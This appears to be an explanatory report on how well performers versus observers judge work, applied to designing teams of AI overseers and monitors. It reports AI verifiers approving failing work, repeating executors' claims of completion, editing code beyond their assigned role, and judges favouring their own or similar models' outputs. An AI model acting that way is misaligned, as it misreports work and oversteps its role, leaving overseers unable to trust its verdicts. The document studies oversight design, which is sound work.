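Suppose 30% of a set of answers are right. Ann gives every answer a 50% chance of being right. Ben gives half of the answers a 70% chance, and 50% of those are right. He gives the other half a 30% chance, and 10% of those are right. Both are 20 points too confident and have a calibration error of 0.04. But Ann's resolution is 0 and Ben's is 0.04, so her Brier score is 0.25 and his is 0.21. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast would remove the overconfidence of both, but Ann's forecasts would still be useless for picking out right answers.

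On countries, the actors had a lower calibration error than the observers (0.051 compared with 0.109) and better resolution (0.124 compared with 0.089). On dates, their advantage came from calibration. But only the actors in the country experiment did better than someone who gave the actor's overall success rate for every answer.

### Why actors sometimes judge themselves better

Koehler and Harvey suggest that actors know which other answers they considered. Someone who hesitates between Niger, Chad and Mali before writing "Niger" has two good reasons to doubt that answer. An observer who sees only "Niger" may not think of the others.

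Earlier work by Koehler supports this explanation. When people had to choose from a fixed list, so that observers saw the alternatives too, actors became more confident than observers. When actors did an unrelated task between answering and judging, their confidence rose to about the observers' level, as if they had forgotten the alternatives. But a delay did not have this effect in the country experiment. Another group of actors named all 60 countries before judging any of their answers, and their average confidence was 37%, almost the same as when actors judged each answer immediately. Perhaps naming more countries kept the alternatives in mind.

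Observers who came up with their own answer did not judge better in any of the three experiments, though they should have if considering alternatives helps. On dates, this was not because they knew less than the actors, since their guesses missed the true year by 126 years on average, compared with 155 for the actors'.

But these observers had already seen the actor's guess, and it influenced theirs. On average, their guesses were 82 years from the actor's, while those of two actors working separately were 167 years apart. An observer who doesn't notice this influence will mistake the similarity for independent evidence that the actor is right. The influence also makes the observers' better guesses less impressive, because they could start from the actor's guess and improve it.

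Koehler and Harvey also consider a simpler explanation, that ordinary observers were already answering the questions in their heads, so telling them to answer would change nothing. The two explanations are compatible. A direct test would vary whether observers answer before or after they see the actor's answer.

### Watching someone treat a patient

Observers judged better than those who acted in some of the experiments in Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997), *Judgments of Decision Effectiveness*. In each of the five experiments, 30 pairs of students, one playing a psychiatrist and the other a nurse, sat side by side and treated eight simulated patients. Each patient had a monthly "happiness index", which the psychiatrist tried to bring into the range 29–31 by prescribing lithium or an antidepressant. A mathematical formula produced the index, and for the hardest patients its values were chaotic.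 After each of the ten prescriptions per patient, both students privately judged the chance that it would work.

In three of the experiments, the nurse also proposed a treatment, but the pair saw only the result of the doctor's treatment. In the last experiment, they also saw what the nurse's treatment would have done.

| Set-up | Treatment judged | Confidence of the person who chose it | Partner's confidence | Success rate |
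|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor chose | Doctor's | 62% | 52% | 37% |
| Both chose, doctor's result shown | Doctor's | 60–69% | 58–67% | 39–43% |
| Both chose, doctor's result shown | Nurse's | 65–74% | 53–59% | 38–39% |
| Both chose, both results shown | Doctor's | 65% | 57% | 26% |
| Both chose, both results shown | Nurse's | 63% | 55% | 25% |

When only the doctor chose, nurses were less overconfident than doctors and had a better Brier score (0.235 against 0.288), though this difference was just short of statistical significance. The advantage came entirely from calibration, because the nurses gave lower estimates. Resolution was almost identical, at 0.0555 for nurses and 0.0552 for doctors, so the nurses were no better at telling which treatments would work.

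When one partner judged a treatment more accurately than the other, the difference was nearly always in calibration. The exception was one experiment in which doctors were also better than nurses at telling which of the nurses' treatments would work.

Harvey and colleagues tested whether people are overconfident about their own decisions because they feel in control of the outcome. The nurses were more confident than the doctors in the treatments the nurses had chosen, even though nobody ever carried them out. Their extra confidence seems to have come from having chosen the treatments, not from having control over the patients.

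Proposing a treatment did not make the nurses better judges of the doctors' treatments. The nurses' advantage disappeared in the three experiments that showed only the doctor's result, and came back in the last one. Harvey and colleagues suggest that doctors lost some confidence when the nurse offered an alternative that might have been better, and regained it when they saw from the results that the alternative was no better. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the fact that doctors started out more confident than nurses in their own treatments and lost this lead within the first few patients.

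Doctors remained overconfident even though they saw their results immediately. Across those three experiments, they overestimated their success by 23 points on the first four patients and 25 points on the last four.

### How long a task will take

An actor may also know something relevant that an onlooker doesn't. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, seated students in pairs and tossed a coin to decide who would act. The actor either counted out 250 sheets of paper or looked for spelling mistakes in a short story. In some pairs, both students estimated how long the actor would take, and in others, how long the actor had taken.

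Across 106 pairs, actors and observers were equally biased in their time estimates. Both tended to underestimate the counting task, which took about 7 minutes, and overestimate the proofreading task, which took about 4. Their average errors were also similar, at 2.7 minutes for actors and 3.0 for observers.

But the actors were better at predicting whether they would be faster or slower than other people. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.38 for actors and −0.06 for observers. Observers agreed with the actors to some extent about who would be fast (a correlation of 0.36), so they had picked up some cues from a few minutes together, but those cues didn't help them predict the actual times.

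The actors' advantage disappeared once both had seen the task done, with correlations of 0.54 for actors and 0.55 for observers. This suggests that actors had predicted better because they knew something about themselves, and that observers could learn the same thing by watching. In a second experiment, 27 students gave a short speech to an observer, and the speakers' and observers' estimates of its length again did not differ significantly.

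Roy and colleagues also review earlier studies, whose results conflict. In two of them, people were more optimistic than observers about when they would finish a task. In Jørgensen's study of software projects, people who were going to work on a project predicted its completion more accurately than people who were not. Their greater knowledge of the work seems to have outweighed any wishful thinking.

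### Predicting what one will do

People are especially optimistic about their own good behaviour. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) summarizes studies in which students predicted what they and other students would do, and researchers then recorded what students did.

| Behaviour | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
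| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Predictions about other people were much closer to the truth in all three cases. In one voting study, however, peers who received five pieces of information about a student predicted who would vote about as well as the students themselves did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.48 for peers and 0.51 for the students. As with the doctors and nurses, the two groups differed mainly in how optimistic they were, and someone who knew about the optimism could correct for it.

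Helzer and Dunning studied why people are more optimistic about their own performance than observers are. Students predicted their own exam scores, and a peer with the same information predicted them too. The students gave more weight to the score they were aiming for, while the peers gave more weight to past scores. Past scores were the better guide, so the peers were less optimistic and more accurate. People considered past behaviour more informative when they were predicting someone else, but the same people thought that anyone predicting them should look at their goals.

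People also seem to exempt themselves from influences they recognize in others. Researchers asked students whether they and other people would help someone pick up spilled puzzle pieces, either when alone or in a group of three. The students predicted that being in a group would reduce other people's helping from 72% to 50%, a drop of 22 percentage points, but would not affect their own. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%, a drop of 27 points, so the students still overestimated how much others would help in both situations.

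Onlookers sometimes have better resolution as well, particularly if they know the person. According to Dunning, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does. Ratings by supervisors and peers also predict surgical trainees' final exam results better than the trainees' own ratings do. The surgical result is probably the most relevant to judging work, because the raters had seen the trainees work. But supervisors and peers perform surgery too, so the result supports having someone else judge the work without showing that the judge should be a non-performer.

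### Circus performers and their managers

*Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) directly compared practitioners with non-practitioners. In the circus industry, creators invent new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. Berg recruited 339 circus professionals and 150 people with no professional connection to the circus. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the professionals were 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs.

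Each person watched 10 videos of new acts, drawn at random from a set of 100. They forecast what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. To check the forecasts, 13,248 members of the public each watched one video and rated how much they enjoyed it. They could also share it and give the performers part of a small cash bonus. That is about 130 viewers per act, enough for a reasonable measure of its popularity.

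Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did, and people who did both jobs fell in between. Managers were no better than people from outside the industry, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that outsiders beat managers on one measure. Outsiders had an advantage because they resemble the audience whose taste set the standard. They would probably have done much worse on a question of technique or safety.

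Creators were the best judges of others' acts but overrated their own. *Six Ways to be an 'Original'* (Grant, 2017) reports that they ranked their own video two places too high in a set of ten. An organization could still use them as judges without much risk from this bias, as long as nobody judged their own act.

The managers' results are surprising because most of them used to be creators, as Lee (2016) notes in an account for Stanford's business school. They had invented acts and presumably still had much of the skill, but they no longer used it. So past practice was not enough to make them good judges. Perhaps current practice keeps judgment sharp, or the managerial role makes it worse. Or the creators who become managers may have been different to begin with, perhaps more cautious.

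Berg addressed this last possibility in a lab experiment by assigning roles at random. "Creators" thought of new product ideas, while "managers" described criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas by their likely success with consumers. Earlier consumer tests had established the correct order. Creators were significantly more likely than managers to rank the best idea first.

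Because roles were assigned at random, the difference can't come from who chooses to become a manager, and because a short exercise was enough, it can't come from years of practice. The creators hadn't worked on the ideas they ranked; they had only done the same kind of task just before judging. Grant describes the exercise as five minutes of brainstorming that made managers as good as creators, but in Lee's account, the managers in this experiment were participants assigned that role. It is still unknown whether five minutes of brainstorming would change how someone judges after years in the job.

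### Skill or openness to new ideas

Berg's explanation is that coming up with ideas involves divergent thinking, a search for unusual possibilities, while evaluating them involves convergent thinking, a comparison with what has worked before. People who only evaluate tend to undervalue anything that doesn't resemble a past success. Under this explanation, divergent thinking could either help people tell good new ideas from bad ones or just make them more favorable to new ideas in general.

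The lab experiment can't separate these effects, because the best of the four products was also highly novel. Someone who knew nothing about products but liked novelty would have had a good chance of ranking it first. If the best product had been conventional, the same preference would have led to worse rankings, and the "managers" might have done best.

The circus study is more informative, since some of the novel acts failed with audiences and others were among the biggest successes. Creators were more accurate than managers about novel acts, and better at predicting the hits. But this too could come from a general preference. If managers rate every novel act 15 points too low, someone who rates each one 15 points higher will be more accurate without being any better at telling the hits from the failures. In the terms used for the doctors and nurses, this would be better calibration with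 the same resolution. To show skill, creators would have to rank the novel acts more accurately than managers do.

Openness seems the more likely explanation for the lab result, since a short exercise is unlikely to teach anyone to recognize a good product. The circus creators may well have skill as well as openness. Openness is valuable when the usual judges reject too many good ideas, but it would be harmful where most novel work is bad.

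INSEAD Knowledge reports that creators with a strong record were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because of overconfidence. Berg makes a narrower claim in his own summary, that creators lost their advantage over managers when their ideas were poor but had succeeded anyway. These creators had learned from misleading feedback. Models rewarded only for their final answers seem to have a similar problem when they judge proofs.

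### Predicting whether a shot will go in

Practitioners' advantage in judging physical movement does look like skill. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed people videos of basketball free throws, half of which went in. Each video stopped at one of ten points between about 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after the start. Viewers answered "in", "out" or "I don't know".

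They compared ten professional players, ten novices, and a group of five coaches and five sports journalists. The coaches and journalists watched as much basketball as the players but didn't play. The last row of the table below shows the share of "in" and "out" answers that were right, calculated from the group averages.

| | Players | Coaches and journalists | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
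| Wrong | 3.8% | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| "I don't know" | 29.5% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct when they made a prediction | about 95% | about 72% | about 80% |

The players were right more often and almost never wrong. Coaches and journalists made more predictions than novices, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate. If anything, experience of watching seems to have made them only more willing to predict.

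The players' advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hand, at about 0.78 seconds, so they must have been reading the shooter's body. They already gave more correct answers than "I don't know" answers after 0.57 seconds, while novices did so only once the ball had left the hand.

A preference for one answer can't explain these results, because half the shots went in and the players made few mistakes of any kind. But the groups were small and weren't randomly assigned, so the professional players may have been unusually good at reading movement before they trained. The test also measured split-second prediction, only a small part of judging basketball. A coach might be much better than a player at explaining why a shot missed or how to correct it.

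*How to Trick Your Opponent*, a review of deception in sport, describes how common-coding theory would explain the players' advantage. According to the theory, people use the same mental representations to perform an action and to perceive it, so learning to make a movement also makes them better at seeing it. Watching can improve perception too, by teaching people where to look.

Aglioti and colleagues tested the link with the motor system by stimulating viewers' brains with a magnetic pulse and measuring the response in their hand and forearm muscles. Watching basketball shots produced a stronger response than watching football kicks or a still image, both in players and in the coaches and journalists, who predicted badly. So a motor system that responds to basketball is not enough for good predictions. But only the players' muscles responded distinctively, at a particular moment, to shots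 that were going to miss.

Evidence from rugby is weaker. In a rugby team, only one or two players take the kicks at goal, so their teammates see many kicks without practising them. Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, asked 35 kickers, 26 other rugby players and 64 people who didn't play rugby to predict the results of kicks from videos that stopped just after the foot hit the ball. They used a measure called d′:

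d′ = z(share of successful kicks predicted to succeed) − z(share of missed kicks predicted to succeed)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell successful kicks from failed ones scores 0, whether they usually predict success or failure. The kickers averaged 0.19, their teammates −0.005 and the others −0.16. For someone who predicts success and failure equally often, a score of 0.19 means being right about 54% of the time.

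Overall, the kickers predicted significantly better than people who didn't play rugby, but not significantly better than their teammates. They did beat their teammates when the video showed the kicker from behind with the goalposts in view. Among players watching from this angle, those who had taken more kicks predicted better, while the number of matches they had watched made no difference. This fits the basketball result, but all three groups were close to chance, and Paolini and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their experience.

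Practice doesn't protect players from bias about their own shots. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes one study in which basketball players were better at predicting the shots they had made themselves, and another in which experts were less accurate than novices about their own misses. Similarly, some language models learn to recognize their own right answers but not their own mistakes.

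### When knowledge gets in the way

Performers can also misjudge how their work will seem to someone who knows less. In a study by Elizabeth Newton, which Grant describes, people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and estimated the chance that a listener would recognize it. They guessed 50% on average, but listeners recognized only 2.5% of the songs. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and struggled to imagine hearing the taps without it.

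Practice can have the same effect. Roy and colleagues describe a study by Hinds in which people underestimated how long a beginner would take to complete a task with a mobile phone or with Lego. They also remembered their own first attempt as quicker than it had been, so looking back on it would not have corrected the mistake.

In both studies, people judged what a task would be like for somebody else. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the reader, so knowing the solution does less harm when a judge is checking a proof. It does more harm when a judge has to decide whether an explanation is clear, an exam question is too hard or a student's unusual method makes sense. A performer may fill in missing steps without noticing.

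### What could carry over to a language model

A proposed answer could easily influence an AI judge's own answer too, because a language model bases each word it writes on the text before it, including any answer it has to judge. If the judge solves the problem after reading that answer, its solution may drift towards it, as the observers' dates did, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Self-reference avoids this at first, because the judge answers before it sees the other answer. But an ordinary judge told to reason before its verdict has already read the answer when it starts reasoning. An experiment that changed this order would be easy to run, and it might explain some of the mixed results on whether reasoning helps.

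Knowledge of rejected alternatives could carry over too, but only if the judge can see them. A model that considered three answers before choosing one has reasons for doubt that don't appear in its final answer. A new copy of the model judging that answer has the same habits and blind spots but can't see the alternatives. This may partly explain why actors sometimes judged their own answers better than observers did, while models tend to accept their own mistakes. Giving the judge the original working would show it the alternatives, but would also expose it to the reasoning that led to the mistake, so the judge might not do better.

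A simple counterpart to Berg's exercise is to have an AI judge produce a few pieces of work of the same kind before it evaluates others. Some judges could use more openness, since models that write tests or checking programs often reject correct work that takes an unexpected approach, much as managers undervalued unusual acts. But the exercise might just make a judge accept more of everything, so a test of it would need to count both the right and the wrong answers the judge accepts.

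The pressures on managers could also affect a model through its training. Grant points out that a manager who backs a bad idea may suffer for it, while nobody finds out about a good idea that the manager rejected. Likewise, if people review only the work that an AI judge accepts, they will see its false acceptances but never its false rejections, and training the judge on what they see will probably make it too strict. Checking a random sample of rejected work would correct this.

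Physical practice has no clear counterpart in a model that only reads and writes. A basketball player learns what a shot feels like, and the muscle responses suggest that this helps the player perceive other people's shots. The more abstract idea behind common-coding theory does apply, perhaps better than it applies to people, because a language model uses the same network to write an answer and to judge one. Yet models often fail to use what they know about solving a problem when they judge answers to it, so shared machinery is evidently not enough for good judgment, as it wasn't for the coaches and journalists.

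Self-esteem and personal ambition are also doubtful explanations for a model's behavior. Students overestimated their exam scores because they put too much weight on the scores they hoped for, and nothing suggests that a model judging an answer has such hopes. It could still imitate how people write about their own work, having learned from their writing. That would explain why some models give higher marks to work labelled as their own, even when the label is false. But an imitated bias might disappear with a different label or a little training, so studies of people are a poor guide to how strong or lasting it would be.

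## How to compose a team of AI overseers

An organization can have several AI overseers read each piece of work and hold it back if any of them finds a fault. A fault then gets through only if every overseer misses it. How often that happens depends on how many faults each one misses and on whether they miss the same ones.

Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second overseer adds nothing. For the cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

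share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two overseers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each overseer misses 20% of faults and the correlation is 0.5, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times what it would be if their misses were independent. The second overseer then catches 40% of the faults the first one misses, instead of 80%.

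### When a weaker member helps

A less accurate overseer can be the better addition to a team if its mistakes are different enough. Suppose the first overseer misses 20% of faults. Candidate A also misses 20%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first overseer's, so together they miss 12%. Candidate B misses 30%, but the correlation is only 0.1, so together they miss about 8%. B is the better choice as long as its correlation with the first overseer is below about 0.33. But a candidate that misses more than 60% of faults would be a worse choice than A even if its misses were independent of the first overseer's.

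Correlation between models' errors is the only reason to choose a less accurate model over a more accurate one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors on true-or-false questions are independent, the best team of a given size consists of the most accurate models. It also gives an example in which that team fails, a medical question about transport along nerve fibres. Four models from four companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got the right answer by three votes to one, while a team made up mostly of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, mostly got it wrong. One chosen question shows only that this can happen, but on three sets of questions, picking models for the new information each one added consistently worked better than picking the most accurate.

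When overseers make different mistakes, they can also hold back more sound work. Suppose two overseers each flag 10% of sound work, and the organization holds work back if either flags it. Together they hold back 19% of sound work if their false alarms are independent, compared with 14.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The organization could reduce this by holding work back only when both overseers flag it, but then a fault gets through if either misses it. If each misses 20% of faults, that happens 36% of the time with independent misses and 28% with a correlation of 0.5. So whether an organization wants overseers that differ depends on how it combines their verdicts.

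### Why large juries add little

Another way to combine verdicts is a jury, in which several judges vote and the majority wins. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a jury of nine models from seven families. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as right. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the jury was worth:

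effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391 were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

The jury of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of questions, the jury was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, though independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

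People also disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where the answers are more definite. The jury was worth 2.0 votes there, and it was right 92.7% of the time, while its best member was right 95.5% of the time. A jury still has some use when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers.

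Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from their five best small judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and the worst scored 88.82%. This is a weak test of juries in general, because the five judges came from only two model families and were given the correct answers. The scoring program may also have marked some right verdicts as wrong on one set of questions, an error no jury could have corrected.

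Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made the results worse. Three judges criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. No debate did as well as its strongest member alone, and the best debate scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for the same model judging once. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge with a confident wrong verdict can persuade one that was right, which can't happen when judges vote separately.

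Turkmen and colleagues calculate how well an unlimited number of equally accurate models could do if the same questions tend to be hard for all of them:

lowest possible error = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and α is each model's accuracy. ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, so it can't be compared directly with the correlation between misses. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the team is still wrong about 12% of the time.

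### Similar models make similar mistakes

To choose overseers that differ, an organization has to measure how alike they are. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

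Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, given the probability each one assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option about 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which suits oversight because conflicting answers show that at least one model is wrong.

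Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This correction may be imperfect, because the accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice versions.

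Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend has continued in newer models, the overseers capable enough to check the strongest systems will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as those systems. But the models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions.

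An overseer that differs from the model it oversees may also teach it better. A large model trained on a smaller model's labels can become more accurate than the smaller model. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the large model improved more when the two were less alike (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). Accounting for the two models' difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity matters less than the first figure suggests.

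### Measuring shared error without an answer key

Overseers are most useful where nobody has the right answers, which is also where their shared mistakes are hardest to measure. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two judges share at least some mistakes. They give each judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two judges each accept both, they are wrong about the same one.

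Suppose two judges read 100 pairs of contradictory statements, each with one true statement and one false. Both judges accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those, they also accept the true one, so even someone without an answer key can tell that the judges share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, both judges reject the true statement. This method can't detect those errors, because a judge who answers correctly also accepts one statement and rejects the other.

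Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the set. Without labels, the method could prove that 2% to 11% were false.

A high result is a clear warning that two judges share mistakes, but a low result doesn't rule this out. Judges trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so the method would detect few of their shared mistakes. An organization that chose the two judges with the lowest result might just be choosing the most consistent ones. The statements in each pair also have to be real opposites, because both statements in a badly written pair could be true.

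The study also tested the common shortcut of picking overseers from different model families and assuming they are independent. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model represents a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

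The formula for joint misses shows why the lower correlation helped so little. If two overseers each miss 20% of faults, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint misses from about 10% to 8%. Reducing both miss rates to 15% at the old correlation lowers them to about 7%. Joint misses also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing the families. In Kohli's jury, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each came from two different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the jury's worth from 2.2 to 1.9 votes.

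This is consistent with the finding that judges add more when they check work from another model family, because that finding concerns how similar a judge is to the writer, while Gorbett and colleagues compared two judges of the same ready-made claims. They note that errors may be more correlated when a model judges another model's own work.

### Overseers that act and overseers that only judge

To test directly whether overseers should also do the task, researchers could build two teams from the same models and count the faults each team misses. The overseers in one team would do the task as well as judge it, while those in the other would only judge. It isn't clear whether anyone has run this experiment, but two recent studies come close.

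*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a manager and eight coders, all copies of one model. Each team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, but doing both was impossible on the test data. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The researchers then tried adding separate reviewers, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Dedicated reviewers therefore had no clear advantage over coders who reviewed each other, though the study measured how safe the programs were, not how accurate the reviews were.

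*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier. In some runs, access controls kept the verifier from editing the work. In others, only the instructions assigned the roles. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times under instructions alone, compared with 72 times under access controls. Teams completed about the same share of tasks in both set-ups, so letting the verifier edit made no clear difference to the results, though the planner and executor also had fewer restrictions in the second set-up.

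The verifiers were bad judges in any case. They approved 49% of the failing work they gave a verdict on, or 22% if runs with no verdict are included. Some approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that verifiers sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would have passed.

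The choice of model mattered a lot. Gemini 3 Flash approved 77% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60%, and GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36%. All three are small models, so leading models might do much better.

### Four ways to build a team

The simplest design has every model do the task and judge the others' work. Better solvers are usually better judges, and the organization doesn't have to train specialists. The circus creators who judged one another's acts well worked in a similar way. But the comparison with people is uncertain, because performers keep learning from each show, while a model's parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it, so doing more of the work doesn't by itself make it a better judge. This design also does nothing to prevent shared mistakes, and it didn't reliably help the coders in the sepsis study.

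An organization can keep this design but bar each model from judging its own work or that of other models in its family. There is good evidence for barring models from judging their own work, because several studies found that they are more lenient towards their own mistakes. There is some support for extending the rule to the family, since judges were found to be more useful on other families' work. But Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour similar models outside their own family, so a rule based on measured similarity would probably work better. The rule could also do harm if it leaves only a weak judge to check a strong model, whose mistakes are hard to catch. Most of the evidence comes from a single judge checking a single writer, so it is an inference that the rule would help a whole team.

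A third design uses evaluators that only judge, so they have no work of their own to favor, and access controls can keep them from overwriting anyone else's. Training a model to judge can clearly improve its judging, and judges can also learn to gather better evidence. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), a separate evaluator inspects an agent's work and refines its checking methods over time. On one set of tasks, average performance fell by 2.7 percentage points when the evaluator could only read existing records, and by 1.6 when its methods stayed fixed. Both effects are small, but both restrictions also lowered performance on the other task sets.

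The TeamBench verifiers count against this design, as do the specialist code judges that did worse than a small general model. The idea that judge-only evaluators miss different faults from performers is a doubtful inference, because developers usually build both from the same general models.

The last design mixes performers with evaluators that only judge. Performers might notice a wrong answer by solving the problem again, while evaluators trained on flawed work might notice a bad step. If so, a mixed team would miss fewer faults than a team of the same size and accuracy made up of only one group. None of the studies of juries or shared error compared the faults that the two groups miss, so this design relies on a larger inference than the other three. Berg's findings on circus professionals who both created and managed don't show whether mixing the groups helps, because each person did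 both jobs.

TeamBench offers some support for mixing models from different companies. A team with a planner from Google and an executor and verifier from Anthropic completed 26.7% of tasks for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team completed 22.7% for $39.58. But team rankings changed a lot between runs. Every team also had the same division of roles, so the result is not evidence for or against mixing performers with judges.

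An organization could test a mixed team on its own work by planting known faults and recording which overseers miss each one. Even with 200 faults, an estimated joint miss rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a small difference between two teams could easily be due to chance.

### When to pass a case to a stronger check

In a team of overseers, a cheap judge can settle the clear cases and pass the rest to a stronger check, which could be a better model, a full set of tests or a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out which cases the judge should pass on. It first assumes that the cheap judge's scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right. The best policy is then to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those that score below a second, lower threshold, and send the rest to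 the stronger check.

The thresholds depend on the costs. Suppose a strong check costs 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 4. For an answer with a score of W, the expected costs are:

- **Accept:** 10 × (1 − W)
- **Reject:** 4 × W
- **Use the strong check:** 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when W is above 0.9, and rejecting has the lowest when W is below 0.25. When W is 0.5, the expected loss is 5 for accepting and 2 for rejecting, so the strong check is worth using.

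A cheap judge needs good resolution as well as calibration, because if most of its scores are in the middle, it will send most cases to the strong check.

In practice the scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results from the strong check come in. They also send a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check. Without these audits, a judge that had become confident about everything could keep accepting wrong answers undetected.

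They tested the method on Sudoku, with a check after each new digit. Using the strong check every time solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. The weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, the reduction was smaller. The method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 strong checks.

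The method controls error rates only on average over all cases, so a cheap judge could be wrong about most cases of one rare kind and still meet its target error rate. This seems especially likely if the judge resembles the writer, because it may then be confident about the mistakes they share.

A team could instead send cases for further checking when two overseers disagree. But in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, two probes disagreed on only about two-fifths of the more accurate one's errors. Some of the agreed cases need checking too, and the overseers' confidence helps to choose which. Among the tenth of agreed claims on which the less confident probe was least sure, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

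### Making the most of expert review

When human experts are the strongest check, their time may limit how much work a team can approve. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify to save that time by dividing the search for errors between two roles.

In OSVerify, the proposer looks for as many possible errors as it can. It reads the whole solution, then splits it into parts, and those into smaller parts, and searches each one. The validator gets the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects a solution if the validator is sure enough that at least one proposed error invalidates it.

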